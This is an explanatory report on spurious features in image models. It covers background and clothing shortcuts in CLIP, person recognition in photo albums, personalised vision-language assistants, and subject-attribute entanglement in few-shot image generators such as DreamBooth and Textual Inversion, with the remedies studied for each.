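### Does training on far more pictures help?

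Most of the networks in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Many had been pretrained, meaning trained on a large general collection before the task itself. The camera-trap and X-ray networks, for instance, were pretrained on ImageNet but still learned to use the scenery or the hospital as a cue. Developers have since pretrained networks on collections hundreds of times larger, which raises the question of whether the greater variety of pictures dilutes any one association until it no longer matters.

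The older results were somewhat encouraging. The better ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues tested extracted more information from backgrounds but also coped better with misleading ones. The background gap fell from 13.6 points in the weakest network, which had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, to 7.8 points in the strongest, which had 80.0%.

CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, did well in a broader comparison. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the pictures in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed a spurious feature, then compared 89 models on the two ends of the ranking. Better models usually score higher at both ends, so the study measured how far each one exceeded expectations:

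effective robustness = accuracy without the spurious feature − accuracy expected from the score with it

The expected accuracy comes from the trend across all the models. CLIP's effective robustness was high, but training a new final layer on ImageNet labels, with the image encoder unchanged, reduced it significantly. The features were the same in both cases, but the new layer combined them differently, and the labels it was trained on had their own associations.

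The same study found that models of very different types tended to have trouble with the same classes. The correlation between two models' per-class gaps averaged 0.69, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the pictures rather than in any particular network.

*From What to How* (2025) also found CLIP more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones. The test measured how well a model could separate pictures of a class from pictures that showed only the spurious feature, such as water without the boat. But CLIP was much worse than the linear classifiers at handling written words in a picture and names with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine. The study listed more than 220 failures, including some due to spurious visual features. Learning from captions seems to weaken some shortcuts and create others.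 A child's name printed on a T-shirt might influence CLIP more than an ordinary classifier.

#### Evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds

Results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, are mixed. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested the original CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, on this dataset.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
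| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's worst group is again waterbirds on land. Its accuracy there is 70.1%, ten points higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Sagawa's team trained on Waterbirds itself, but 18 points lower than its own accuracy on waterbirds on water. CLIPpy, a related model trained on only 12 million pictures, was less sensitive to the background. Training on more pictures is therefore not the only way to reduce the effect, and evidently isn't sufficient.

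A comparison on sea turtles is less favourable to CLIP. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to the spurious regions of pictures and measured the loss of accuracy. These are the results for pictures of loggerhead turtles with noise added to the background.

| Network | Original pictures | Noise in the background |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 23.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 53.8% |
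| ViT-B/32, standard training | 76.9% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP training | 84.6% | 30.8% |

The last two networks have the same design, but the one with CLIP's training lost far more accuracy. CLIP's advantage over other networks therefore does not hold for every class. The test doesn't show which training is better in general, because it covers only one class and one background, and the networks may differ in how they react to noise of any kind.

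Wang and colleagues created the CounterAnimal dataset in 2024 to challenge CLIP. It contains real photographs of animals, split into a "common" set with their usual backgrounds and a "counter" set with less usual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps of more than 5 points between the two sets for every CLIP model in the original test.

Two later studies dispute that the background causes these gaps. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* applied OCCAM, which separates objects from their surroundings before classifying them. For two of the CLIP models, the gap stayed at around 10 and 6 points. If the background had caused the whole gap, removing it should have closed most of it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of pixels to see which ones affected CLIP's answers, and attributed the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture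 and confusion between similar species.

This criticism seems fair, and it applies to natural photographs in general. An animal on an unusual background may also be further from the camera or partly turned away. Pasting the animal onto a new background controls for this but introduces rough edges and odd lighting. *Concept Regions Matter* therefore introduced COVAR, a test that systematically varies background, viewpoint and scale for each type of animal or object, and used it to compare 18 versions of CLIP. CounterAnimal remains good evidence that CLIP's accuracy falls on less typical photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the background is the cause. Because it was designed to expose CLIP's failures, it also can't show how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs.

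#### Models that answer in words

Multimodal language models accept a picture and a question and reply in text. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and Moayeri, 2025) used GPT-4 and object detectors to find spurious cues for these models without human labelling. Removing the cues made the models less accurate at recognising objects that were present. When an object was absent, the cues made the models more than ten times as likely to report it.

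A user would notice the second type of error more, as when a model reports a child in a photo of a sun hat on a coat hook. The tenfold increase is relative, so the practical risk depends on how often the model reports an absent object when the cue is absent too. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would matter less than one from 3% to 30%. Hosseini and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by asking the question in several ways and by prompting the models to reason before answering.

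Work from 2026 offers little evidence that scale alone removes spurious associations. In the camera experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, the association still affected recognition after training on 6.4 million pictures. Dawood and colleagues found confounded predictions with every modelling approach they examined and traced them to the data.

A pretrained model that hasn't been trained on the family's album can't have learned these parents' habits with hats, although it may have learned from web images to associate hats with children. If someone then trains a new final layer on the album, that layer learns from labels that mostly fit the hat rule. A more reliable face cue should help, but CLIP became less robust after training on ImageNet labels, which suggests that this step can undo the benefit of pretraining.

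### One known cue at a time

Most of these tests examine a single cue that the researchers knew in advance. Waterbirds has two backgrounds, CelebA is usually scored on one pair of attributes, and the image of the cat with elephant skin sets one texture against one shape. Testing a single known cue makes the results easy to interpret, but also makes the problem easier than it would be in a personal photo album.

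In a real album, the cues occur together. Children in hats may also be on sand, in bright light, squinting, and photographed from above with the same phone. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Two labels and five such features make 2 × 2⁵ = 64 groups, so an album of 1,000 pictures has fewer than 16 per group on average. In a skewed album, many groups would have no pictures on which to measure accuracy.

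Pasting also breaks connections that would hold in a photograph. A lake behind a cut-out bird doesn't change the light on its feathers, whereas moving a real child from the beach to the kitchen changes the clothes, the light and the pose. If accuracy dropped sharply after such a move, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Changing one feature at a time doesn't fully solve this, because a classifier whose accuracy barely drops may still depend on the other features. For example, someone could digitally remove the hats from the hat family's pictures and find that the classifier still recognised the children, without discovering that it relied on the sand.

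## Recognition systems that learn from one person's pictures

A photo program that labels the people in an album by name, rather than as "child" or "adult", has to cope with changes of clothes, light and pose all at once. A person's face and build last for years, so they are the core features. A yellow raincoat identifies someone only while they are wearing it, so it becomes a spurious feature when the program has to recognise the same person on another day.

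*Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh et al., 2017) measured how much such programs depend on clothing and occasion by dividing the same albums into training and test photos in four different ways.

### Four ways to divide an album

The albums come from PIPA ("People In Photo Albums"), a collection of 37,107 photographs from personal Flickr accounts. Annotators drew boxes around 63,188 heads and identified 2,356 people, including many seen from behind. The program trains on about ten labelled photos of each person. In each test, it gets a photo with one head marked and has to choose the right name from a fixed list. The researchers split each person's photos in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

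The Original split, which came with the dataset, often puts photos taken one after another into different halves. The Album split keeps each Flickr album in one half as far as possible. The Time split separates a person's oldest photos from the newest, although many dates were missing or wrong. For the Day split, the researchers checked the photos by eye and separated them only where they saw firm evidence of a different date, such as another season or event, or a visible change in hairstyle, make-up, headwear or clothes. They dropped anyone whose photos they couldn't divide this way.

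Even a very crude program shows how easy the Original split is. It shrinks and blurs each head to 40 by 40 pixels, then copies the name from the training head with the most similar pixels. With 581 people to choose from, it was right 33.8% of the time, whereas always naming the most photographed person would have scored 0.8%. On the Day split, it scored 6.8%. When a split puts photos from the same burst in both halves, the test contains near-copies of training photos.

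### What happened when the clothes changed

The main system cuts five regions out of each photo: the face, the head, the upper body, the whole body and the whole scene. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, turns each region into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier learns to name people from those numbers. The full version combines 17 of these lists, called cues. Some come from copies of the network that the researchers trained further on celebrity faces or on lasting traits such as age and gender.

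This combination named 91.7% of people correctly with the Original split and 49.2% with the Day split, on the photos the researchers used to develop the system. The next table gives the results on a separate set of test photos. DeepID2+ is a dedicated face recogniser that its developers trained on about 290,000 faces.

| Cue | Original | Album | Time | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most photographed person | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
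| Raw pixels of the head | 33.8% | 27.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Body | 69.6% | 59.3% | 44.9% | 20.4% |
| Head | 76.4% | 67.5% | 57.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepID2+ face recogniser | 68.1% | 65.5% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| 17 cues combined | 86.8% | 78.7% | 69.3% | 46.5% |
| 17 cues and DeepID2+, weighted | 90.4% | 86.3% | 80.7% | 70.6% |

The body cue beats the face recogniser on the Original split but does about a third as well on the Day split. The body box includes the head, so the network could have used the face, though only at a small size. The head cue also loses more than half its accuracy. Its box includes the hair, any hat and a little of the background, all of which can change from day to day.

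It seems unlikely that the people in the Day split are simply harder to recognise. The split has only 199 of the 581 people in the test photos and 65 of the 366 in the development photos, and a shorter list makes it easier to pick the right name. It also has slightly more training photos per person, about 12 instead of 11 in the test set. The face recogniser is the best control, because it was tested on the same people in the same photos and lost less than seven points. Most of the body cue's loss must therefore come from things that change while a face stays the same.

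Clothes are only one of the differences in the Day split. People may also have new haircuts, different companions and different weather behind them, so the results can't separate the effect of clothing from that of the background. The scene seems to matter less than the person, since adding the whole scene to the face, head and body cues changed accuracy by less than half a point on every split.

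The averages also don't show how many people were never named correctly. On the Day split, the combination of 17 cues failed completely on 40 people, about a fifth of the total. Adding the face recogniser cut this to 12. On the Original split, the version with the face recogniser failed completely on only one of 581 people.

Real photo collections also include strangers, whom a recognition system should leave unnamed. To test this, Oh and colleagues had the system name a person only when its score passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly named an average of one stranger or false face detection per photo. At that setting, it correctly named 76% of the known people on the Original split and 25% on the Day split, counting only people whose faces a detector could find.

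#### Adding a face recogniser is not enough

Giving a system better information may not fix the problem. The researchers combined the face recogniser's 1,024 numbers with the 69,632 numbers from the other 17 cues and trained the classifier on all of them. Although this larger system had all the face recogniser's information, it scored 51.0% on the Day split of the development photos, while the recogniser alone scored 60.5%.

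The researchers attributed this to the difference in size between the two lists. They rescaled the lists to equal length and multiplied the face recogniser's numbers by a weight, which raised the score to 70.6%. The best weight was 0.6 for the Original split and 1.5 for the Day split. A developer who tuned the weight on a random half of a family's album would presumably choose a value near 0.6, because clothes are more useful for identifying people in photos from the same afternoon. Oh and colleagues recommend about 1.5 when nobody knows how much people's appearance will change.

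### When clothing is good evidence

A program that ignored clothes would lose a lot of accuracy. A standard face detector found no face in 31.6% of PIPA's annotated heads, usually because the person had turned away or something blocked their face. The system with all its cues still named about 80% of these people correctly on the Original split, but only about 20% on the Day split.

Face recognisers are of little use when a photo doesn't show the face clearly. DeepID2+ produced no output for 17% of the people in PIPA, because it first has to locate landmarks on the face. In the first version of the study, Oh et al. (2015) compared their head cue with DeepFace, a recogniser trained on a large private collection. DeepFace was right about 90% of the time on frontal faces but no better than chance on the rest. The head cue scored 82% on frontal faces and 70% on the others.

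Suppose a family of four spends an afternoon at the beach, and only one daughter wears a yellow raincoat. The raincoat identifies her in that afternoon's pictures, even from behind, so a program should use it. But by the following spring her little brother has inherited the raincoat, and a program that still relies on it would label him as his sister with high confidence.

A program could use the photos' dates to compare clothes only between photos taken a few hours apart, and rely on faces otherwise. The dates in PIPA are noisy, which suggests this may work less well on old or re-uploaded pictures. Oh and colleagues suggest using dates, locations and camera data to recognize people seen from behind on a different day, which they consider the main unsolved part of the problem.

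Clothing also helps recognition within one occasion when training photos are scarce. The full system recognised about 67% of people on the Original split and 35% on the Day split with one training photo per person, and about 92% and 83% with 25 photos each. The gap between the splits shrinks from 32 points to 9, as expected if more photos include more outfits. However, not everyone in the collection has 25 photos, so the larger training sets probably cover a different and smaller group of people.

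### Do newer systems still depend on clothes?

AlexNet was already old when the second version of the study came out. Oh and colleagues compared their results with those of COCO, a system that uses larger networks and detects the face and body more precisely. COCO scored 92.8% on the Original split and 61.7% on the Day split. This 31-point drop is still large, but much smaller than the body cue's. Face recognition has improved much since then, so a current system would probably do better on both splits whenever a face is visible.

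The recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, pedestrian re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) reports results for LTCC, a collection with a test in which people have changed their clothes. DIFFER, a method designed to separate identity from other visible traits, reaches a mean average precision of 31.6%. The score would be 100% if the program ranked every correct picture above all the incorrect ones, so at 31.6% many correct matches are well down the list.

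The re-identification result isn't comparable with the accuracy figures for PIPA, because re-identification pictures are typically low in resolution and show people standing or walking, which makes faces less useful to a program than they would be in a family album. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that larger networks have solved recognition across changes of clothing in general.

The same source gives 13.5% for ICSM, a method that learns without any identity labels. The difference makes sense, because when pictures of a woman in a red coat and in a blue shirt are labeled with the same name, the program has direct evidence that the coat doesn't identify her. Without such labels, it has to work out that two different-looking pictures show the same person. A photo program that sorts an album by person before anyone has been named has much the same problem, at least for pictures without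 clear faces.

### Models trained on one person's view

People wearing head-mounted cameras don't choose when to take each picture, but the pictures still depend on what they look at and pick up. Bambach, Zhang and colleagues used such cameras in *Exploring Inter-Observer Differences in First-Person Object Views using Deep Learning Models* to find out how much one person's habits affect what a network learns about ordinary objects.

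Ten pairs of parents and toddlers played with the same 24 toys in the same small room, with a camera on each person's head. The videos lasted about eight minutes on average. The researchers cropped the toys from one frame every five seconds, which gave each wearer about 1,070 pictures, or 45 per toy. They left out three wearers whose videos didn't include every toy. For each of the remaining 17, they trained ten copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using only that wearer's pictures. They tested all the networks on the same 3,072 close-up photos, which showed each toy from many angles.

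Accuracy averaged 61%, compared with about 4% for guessing. It varied widely between wearers, although they all had the same toys and the same room, and even more between toys. For one wearer, the networks recognised the best-learned toy 96% of the time and the worst-learned 7% of the time.

Bambach and colleagues looked for properties of the pictures that could explain this. Having more, sharper and more varied pictures went with higher accuracy, and variety appeared to be essential. The networks' internal responses showed that they used more of a toy's parts when the wearer had seen it from many sides, which may explain why variety helped. If someone only ever holds a toy car with the roof towards them, the network can only learn to recognise the car from that side. The roof is part of the car, unlike a hat on a child, but a network that relies on it alone fails in the same way when the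 view changes.

Two newer network designs, both better than the chosen one on ImageNet, memorised the small training sets within a few passes and did worse on the close-up photos. One was barely better than chance. This fits the earlier finding that larger models can do worse on the rarest groups, though the designs compared here differed in more than size.

The 61% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the close-up photos to decide when to stop training. They also trained on all of each wearer's pictures, so there is no score on that wearer's own view to compare the 61% with. The study shows that one person's habits limit what a network learns, but not how much worse the network does on unfamiliar views than on familiar ones.

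The study pooled toddlers and parents to get enough camera wearers. Bambach's group had earlier compared the two and found that networks trained on the toddlers' views did better than those trained on the parents'.

### Assistants that get a few reference pictures

Developers can now personalise a multimodal language model so that people can ask it about "Anna" or "my mug". They can train a few new word-like tokens to stand for Anna, keep her pictures in a database that the model searches, or put the pictures into the prompt with the question.

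Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, but skewed pictures can still mislead it. If all five reference pictures show Anna in a sun hat, they don't show whether her name goes with the face or the hat. The model must rely on what it learned in general training about how names work.

*Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Baid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called Personal-VCL-Bench. One of its tasks uses recordings from a household of six people who wore cameras for several days. The model is given about five pictures of a housemate from the first day and has to determine whether that person appears in a picture from the sixth or seventh day. Like PIPA's Day split, the delay rules out near-identical pictures, but nobody checked that the housemates were wearing different clothes.

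Guessing would score 50%. The best of the seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 88.8%, and all seven did better with the full set of reference pictures than with one. When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 73.5%. They had told the model to describe clothing, hats and jewellery as well as hair and build, and to leave out the background. Parts of each description could therefore have been out of date by the sixth day, though a description also loses details of the face, which may matter more.

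#### Telling the model to ignore the room

In a harder task from the same benchmark, the model is given five clips from one camera wearer and has to decide whether a new clip comes from the same person. Wearers hardly appear in their own videos, apart from their hands and sleeves. When the new clip comes from someone else, that person is doing the same thing in the same apartment, so recognising the apartment doesn't help.

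The prompt warns the model about the camera rig, the apartment, the housemates and the action, with the note that "none of those are evidence of identity". With all five reference clips, the seven models scored between about 50% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 84% on a sample of 90 clips, excluding ambiguous cases, and relied mostly on the wearer's belongings and appearance.

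The scores don't show whether the models still relied on the room. The benchmark averages accuracy on matching and non-matching clips, so a model that always answered "yes" because the kitchen looked familiar would score exactly 50%. A model that always answered "no" would get the same score, and one that guessed at random would get it on average. One of the seven models scored exactly 50.0%. Every model also received the same warning, so the results don't show how much the warning helped.

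Xue and colleagues improved the results by having a model list the wearer's features, belongings and habits from the reference clips, then choose which entries to check against the original video. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 55.7% to 72.8%. In one failure, the system relied on its written note about a bracelet without checking the video again, and matched it to a different bracelet.

The benchmark removes the room as a shortcut, but clothing still counts as legitimate evidence. That is reasonable for clips from one day, although a model that recognised a sleeve would get the same credit as one that recognised a hand.

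#### Recognising the person or recalling the facts

Other benchmarks from 2026 give conflicting results about where personalised models go wrong. *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lhim and Park, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer corresponds to a particular mistake. The most common mistake was reasoning about the wrong person or object. The best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83.1% overall, compared with 25% for guessing.

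Models had scored nearly perfectly on earlier tests, but the pictures in those tests often showed only the subject. Kim and colleagues chose cluttered scenes with similar-looking people or objects near the subject. One model did much better when they marked the right person with a box, which supports their view that poor recognition was limiting its performance.

*Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The models had to describe a new picture using a history of earlier pictures and conversations, which also contained lookalikes. They were reasonably good at recognising who was in the picture but much worse at bringing up the right facts about that person. However, the team created the new pictures from the reference pictures with an image generator, and rejected results in which the subjects didn't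 visibly match. That probably made recognition easier than in a real album, where the same person turns up years later in different clothes. The cluttered scenes are therefore a better guide to performance on a family's photos.

The two studies also guard against different shortcuts. Oh, Yu and colleagues designed questions that a model can't answer from the conversations without looking at the picture. Kim and colleagues cropped the surroundings out of their reference pictures so that a model couldn't associate Anna's name with her sofa.

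Cropping keeps whatever the person is wearing. *Ego* (2026), a personalisation method that selects the parts of each reference picture that best represent the subject, may have the same limitation. It could well discard the sofa, but if Anna wears her sun hat in every picture, it may select the hat as one of the parts that best represent her.

Kim and colleagues did include one task in which the subject's appearance changes. The model has to identify how a new picture differs from the reference pictures, such as in a friend's hairstyle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the reference pictures in its prompt, scored 94.3%. Yo'LLaVA, which compresses a person into a few trained tokens, scored 42.3%. The researchers suspect that the compression loses fine detail. A model that keeps only a summary of Anna also can't recheck the pictures to see whether the hat was part of her appearance or just something she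 was wearing.

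## Image generators taught from a few photographs

A recognition system that has learned to associate Anna's name with her sun hat makes mistakes on only some pictures, but an image generator with the same fault may put the hat in every picture it makes of her, including one of her asleep in bed. This fault is called entanglement, which means that incidental content, such as clothing or background, has become part of a learned concept. Captions contribute a lot to the problem, because people usually teach a generator a new subject from three to five photographs with captions that leave out nearly everything except the subject.

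### How a generator learns a new subject

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, add random noise, and have a network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The loss is the squared error of the estimate:

loss = average of ‖noise added − estimate(noisy picture, amount of noise, caption)‖²

The program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Some models estimate the clean picture instead of the noise, but in both cases the caption helps the network predict what the noise hides.

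A model trained this way can draw a girl, but not a particular girl. Textual Inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a new word to stand for her. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, 2024) describes how Textual Inversion starts the new word with the vector of a general class, such as "dog", and then adjusts that vector over 3,000 to 5,000 steps to lower the loss on the photographs. The rest of the model doesn't change, which preserves what it learned earlier, but one vector can encode few details of a face.

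Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, adjust the model's weights instead. They caption every photograph with a rare string of letters and the subject's class, as in "a zwx dog", and train the whole network for about 1,000 steps, which takes around five minutes. This captures more detail, but "dog" can drift until it means this one dog. To prevent that, the original model first makes about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", and training includes them under that caption:

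total loss = loss on the subject's photographs + λ × loss on the model's own pictures of the class

The added term is the prior-preservation loss, and λ sets its weight. In a test on 15 subjects, the loss reduced the similarity between ordinary members of the class and the subject from 0.664 to 0.493. Pictures of the subject also became slightly more varied.

Prior preservation protects the word "girl" much more than the made-up word. If the girls in the model's own pictures are mostly bareheaded, prior preservation trains the model to keep drawing "a girl" that way, but the model can still learn that "a zwx girl" means a girl in a hat.

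### The same photographs with two captions

Suppose someone trains an image generator to depict a family's daughter from five photographs, and she wears a hat in all of them. Let 1 stand for a hat and 0 for a bare head. Under heavy noise, the picture barely shows whether she is wearing a hat, so the network has to rely on the caption. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then the probability of a hat given the caption. The starting estimates below are invented.

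| Caption on all five photographs | Estimate before training | Squared error | Push towards "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a zwx girl" | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| "a photo of a zwx girl wearing a hat" | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

The push is the gradient, 2 × (1 − estimate). In Textual Inversion, only the vector for "zwx" can change, so with the short caption only that vector can account for the hat. The longer caption already accounts for the hat before training starts, so the push is 18 times weaker. Gradient starvation in classifiers works the same way, but here it helps because the feature that loses its signal is unwanted in the new word.

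When the user later types "a photo of a zwx girl", the generator trained on short captions adds a hat. The one trained on longer captions has learned little connection between "zwx" and hats, so it should add one about as often as for any other girl.

If four of the five photographs show a hat and no caption mentions it, the best estimate of the probability of a hat is 0.8, so a well-trained generator would put one in about four out of five new pictures. A single bareheaded photograph therefore weakens the association without removing it. Naming the hat in the other four captions would let the model associate it with the word "hat" instead of "zwx".

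Even a caption that includes "wearing a hat" describes only some hat, not this straw one with a blue ribbon. The details missing from the caption still affect what the new word comes to mean. DreamBooth also changes the model's weights, so the phrase "wearing a hat" could itself come to mean the straw hat, and prior preservation with pictures of girls does little to prevent that.

### Evidence from faulty pictures and attention maps

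Ruiz and colleagues list three main ways in which DreamBooth fails. It may not produce the requested scene, particularly a rare one such as the moon. The scene may change the subject's appearance, which they call "context-appearance entanglement", as when a backpack took on different colours in different settings. And the model may overfit, returning pictures much like the training photographs, especially when the prompt resembles the original setting. The hat problem is closer to overfitting than to entanglement, which runs in the opposite direction because the prompt alters the subject. A user who asks for the daughter on a beach would probably be more likely to get the hat than one who asks for her in a library.

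A learned word can crowd out the rest of a prompt during cross-attention, the step where text influences the picture. For each region of the unfinished picture, the network gives every word a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. A word's key helps determine its weight, and its value is what it contributes. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) mapped these weights for a dog learned by Textual Inversion. The new word drew attention across the entire image instead of just the dog, and the generator ignored the rest of the prompt.

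Perfusion gives the new word the attention key of its general category, such as "teddy" for one particular teddy bear, and learns only the values. That should stop the word from affecting the background. The method seems less suited to excluding a hat that a girl wears in the photos, because the hat is in the same area as the girl and the learned values could still include it.

The attention map illustrated the effect, and *Decoupled Guidance* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 39 subjects with 25 prompts each. When the prompt contained an ordinary word such as "dog", attention was spread fairly evenly. When that word was replaced with one learned by Textual Inversion, the new word received a median of 86% of the attention, and more than 80% in 94% of cases. A prompt for a "bareheaded" girl would be unlikely to work if "bareheaded" had to share the remaining attention with all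 the other words.

The researchers changed only that word, so it must have caused the shift in attention. The evidence that this shift makes generators ignore prompts is less direct. As training went on, the word's share of attention and the images' likeness to the subject both rose, while the images' match with the prompt fell. Using up to five learned words for the subject, in case one was too few to hold its details, made the match even worse.

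#### Closed eyes that bring a face with them

A generator can also wrongly learn the subject of the photographs when it is meant to learn only an attribute. In *Lego*, Motamed, Paudel and Van Gool (2023) tried to teach generators the adjective concept "closed eyes", for which the face is incidental. Textual Inversion failed even with photographs of several subjects, whose features leaked into new pictures. Custom Diffusion, which adjusts part of the network, learned closed eyes from a cat and then gave cat features to Batman and a doll.

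Lego uses two photographs with the concept and two without it. It learns a separate word for the subject from both pairs, so the word for "closed eyes" no longer has to describe the cat as well. It also pulls the concept's words towards synonyms and away from antonyms. A visual question-answering model found closed eyes in 111 of 200 pictures made this way and in 75 of 200 made from a plain text description. People preferred Lego's version 74.5% of the time. Those scores don't measure how much leakage Lego removed, because they compare it with plain prompts, not Textual Inversion. The only evidence on leakage is example pictures, although the method's approach is consistent with the arithmetic above. For the daughter, it would mean including bareheaded photographs and giving the hat its own word.

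### Captions that name the hat

Kim, Park and Rhee (2024) tested the caption remedy in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*. They distinguish five kinds of unwanted content: backgrounds, nearby objects, objects tied to the subject (such as a hat), the subject's pose, and, when someone wants to copy only a style, the things depicted in the reference images. The table adapts their four kinds of caption to the hat example.

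| What the caption covers | Hat example | What happened in their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's class only | "a zwx girl" | Unwanted objects often came back |
| Unwanted objects named | "a zwx girl in a hat" | Much less entanglement |
| Unwanted objects described | "a zwx girl in a straw hat with a blue ribbon" | Often less still |
| Subject described as well | "a freckled zwx girl in a straw hat with a blue ribbon" | The subject lost some of her own details |

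The same logic explains the last row. If the caption mentions the freckles, the model is less likely to associate them with the new word, and they may be missing when the user types "a zwx girl". The researchers therefore recommend captions that describe everything except the subject, and they used GPT-4 to write them.

They then showed 130 people pairs of pictures, one from ordinary DreamBooth and one from DreamBooth trained with these captions.

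| Question | Ordinary captions | Detailed captions | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better likeness to the subject | 36.2% | 40.6% | 23.2% |
| Less unwanted content | 10.9% | 68.8% | 20.3% |
| Better match with the prompt | 7.8% | 59.7% | 32.5% |
| Better overall | 15.5% | 70.9% | 13.6% |

The detailed captions removed unwanted content with no apparent loss of likeness. The percentages combine different kinds of unwanted content, so they give no separate figure for tied objects. The attention maps include one case of tied objects, a drawing of a girl. The new word's attention spread to unwanted objects with ordinary captions but stayed on the girl with detailed ones.

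One of the method's failures also supports the explanation. Strong facial expressions kept reappearing in new pictures when GPT-4 had not described them, and adding them to the captions fixed this. The remedy therefore depends on a person or program recognising that a feature is incidental. A captioner that treated the hat as part of the girl's appearance would follow its instructions and leave it out of the caption.

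Kim, Park and Rhee also compared their captions with two alternatives. Listing unwanted content in a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid, did not reliably remove it after training. Cutting the subject out of its background before training made it harder to change the subject's pose or generate images that matched the prompt.

### Masks, background words and negative attention

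*Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses masks less drastically. It adds a second learned word for each photograph, an "attractor", to account for everything but the subject. Each training caption contains the subject's word, the attractor, or both. Masks restrict the loss to the relevant part of the picture, and a further loss pushes the two words apart. The further loss helped when its weight rose gradually, but keeping it at full weight throughout gave worse results than leaving it out. The complete method improved both Textual Inversion and NeTI, a more elaborate relative, on measures of likeness and prompt match.

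A mask drawn around the girl may well include the hat, as with cropped reference pictures, and minimizing the loss would then associate the hat with the word that stands for her.

Jeong and Kim (2025), in *MINDiff*, leave training alone and intervene while the picture is being made. Their program computes attention for the full prompt, and again for a prompt that names only the subject. It then subtracts part of the second result in the background:

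adjusted result = result for full prompt − λ × background mask × result for subject alone

The user can set the strength λ for each picture. A value of 0.6 often worked well, but with a poor choice the picture could lose the subject or not match the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method beat prior preservation for some settings of the two methods. On version 2.1 it had no clear advantage, though it still doesn't require a second round of training.

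MINDiff identifies the background as the regions where the subject's word receives little attention. If the model has already learned the hat as part of the word's meaning, the word will probably receive high attention in the hat's region, so MINDiff will treat the hat as part of the subject and won't subtract it. The method is better suited to a beach behind the girl than to something on her head.

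Kim, Shin and colleagues' 2026 remedy keeps the learned word for the subject out of the prompt. One pass through the network uses only that word, and another uses an ordinary prompt such as "a girl in the snow". The program then combines the two noise estimates, each with its own strength, so the words no longer compete for attention. But the learned word has no caption around it during training, so it has to represent the whole photograph. Old backgrounds leaked into new pictures when the program didn't use a mask to confine the learned word to the subject's region. For the daughter, that region would probably include the hat.

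*Equilibrated Diffusion* (2026) also uses subject masks, and separates a subject from its style and background by frequency, roughly the difference between broad shapes and fine detail. It reports better likeness than competing methods while still following the prompt closely. A hat and a face both have broad shapes and fine detail, so what happens to the hat may again depend on the masks. Of all these remedies, detailed captions address the hat problem most directly, because a caption can name the hat separately from the head under it.

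### Likeness, editability and copied backgrounds

Tewel and colleagues describe a conflict in personalisation between preserving the subject's identity and showing the subject in new poses and places. A model that copies its photographs does well on likeness but badly on editability. A better method can still improve both. In Ruiz and colleagues' survey, people preferred DreamBooth to Textual Inversion for likeness by 68% to 22%, and for following the prompt by 81% to 12%.

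Researchers usually score likeness by comparing CLIP or DINO embeddings of the generated picture with those of the reference photographs. These scores compare whole pictures, so a copied background inflates them. Another score, CLIP-T, compares the generated picture with the prompt.

A generator that did nothing but return one of its reference photographs would do very well. In Ruiz and colleagues' data, real photographs of the same subject had an average DINO similarity of 0.774. With five references, and assuming that this average excludes comparing a photograph with itself, the copier would score:

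(1 + 4 × 0.774) / 5 ≈ 0.82

In Ruiz and colleagues' main comparison, DreamBooth scored at most 0.696 on DINO, which measures how closely generated images resemble real photographs of the subject. A model that simply copied its training photographs would score poorly on CLIP-T, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, but only on prompts that ask for something the photographs don't show.

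Kim, Shin and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They calculated CLIP similarity for whole pictures, then again after cropping to the subject.

| Method | Likeness, whole picture | Likeness, subject only | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.809 | 0.876 | 0.273 |
| DreamBooth | 0.803 | 0.886 | 0.300 |
| Decoupled Guidance | 0.797 | 0.900 | 0.303 |
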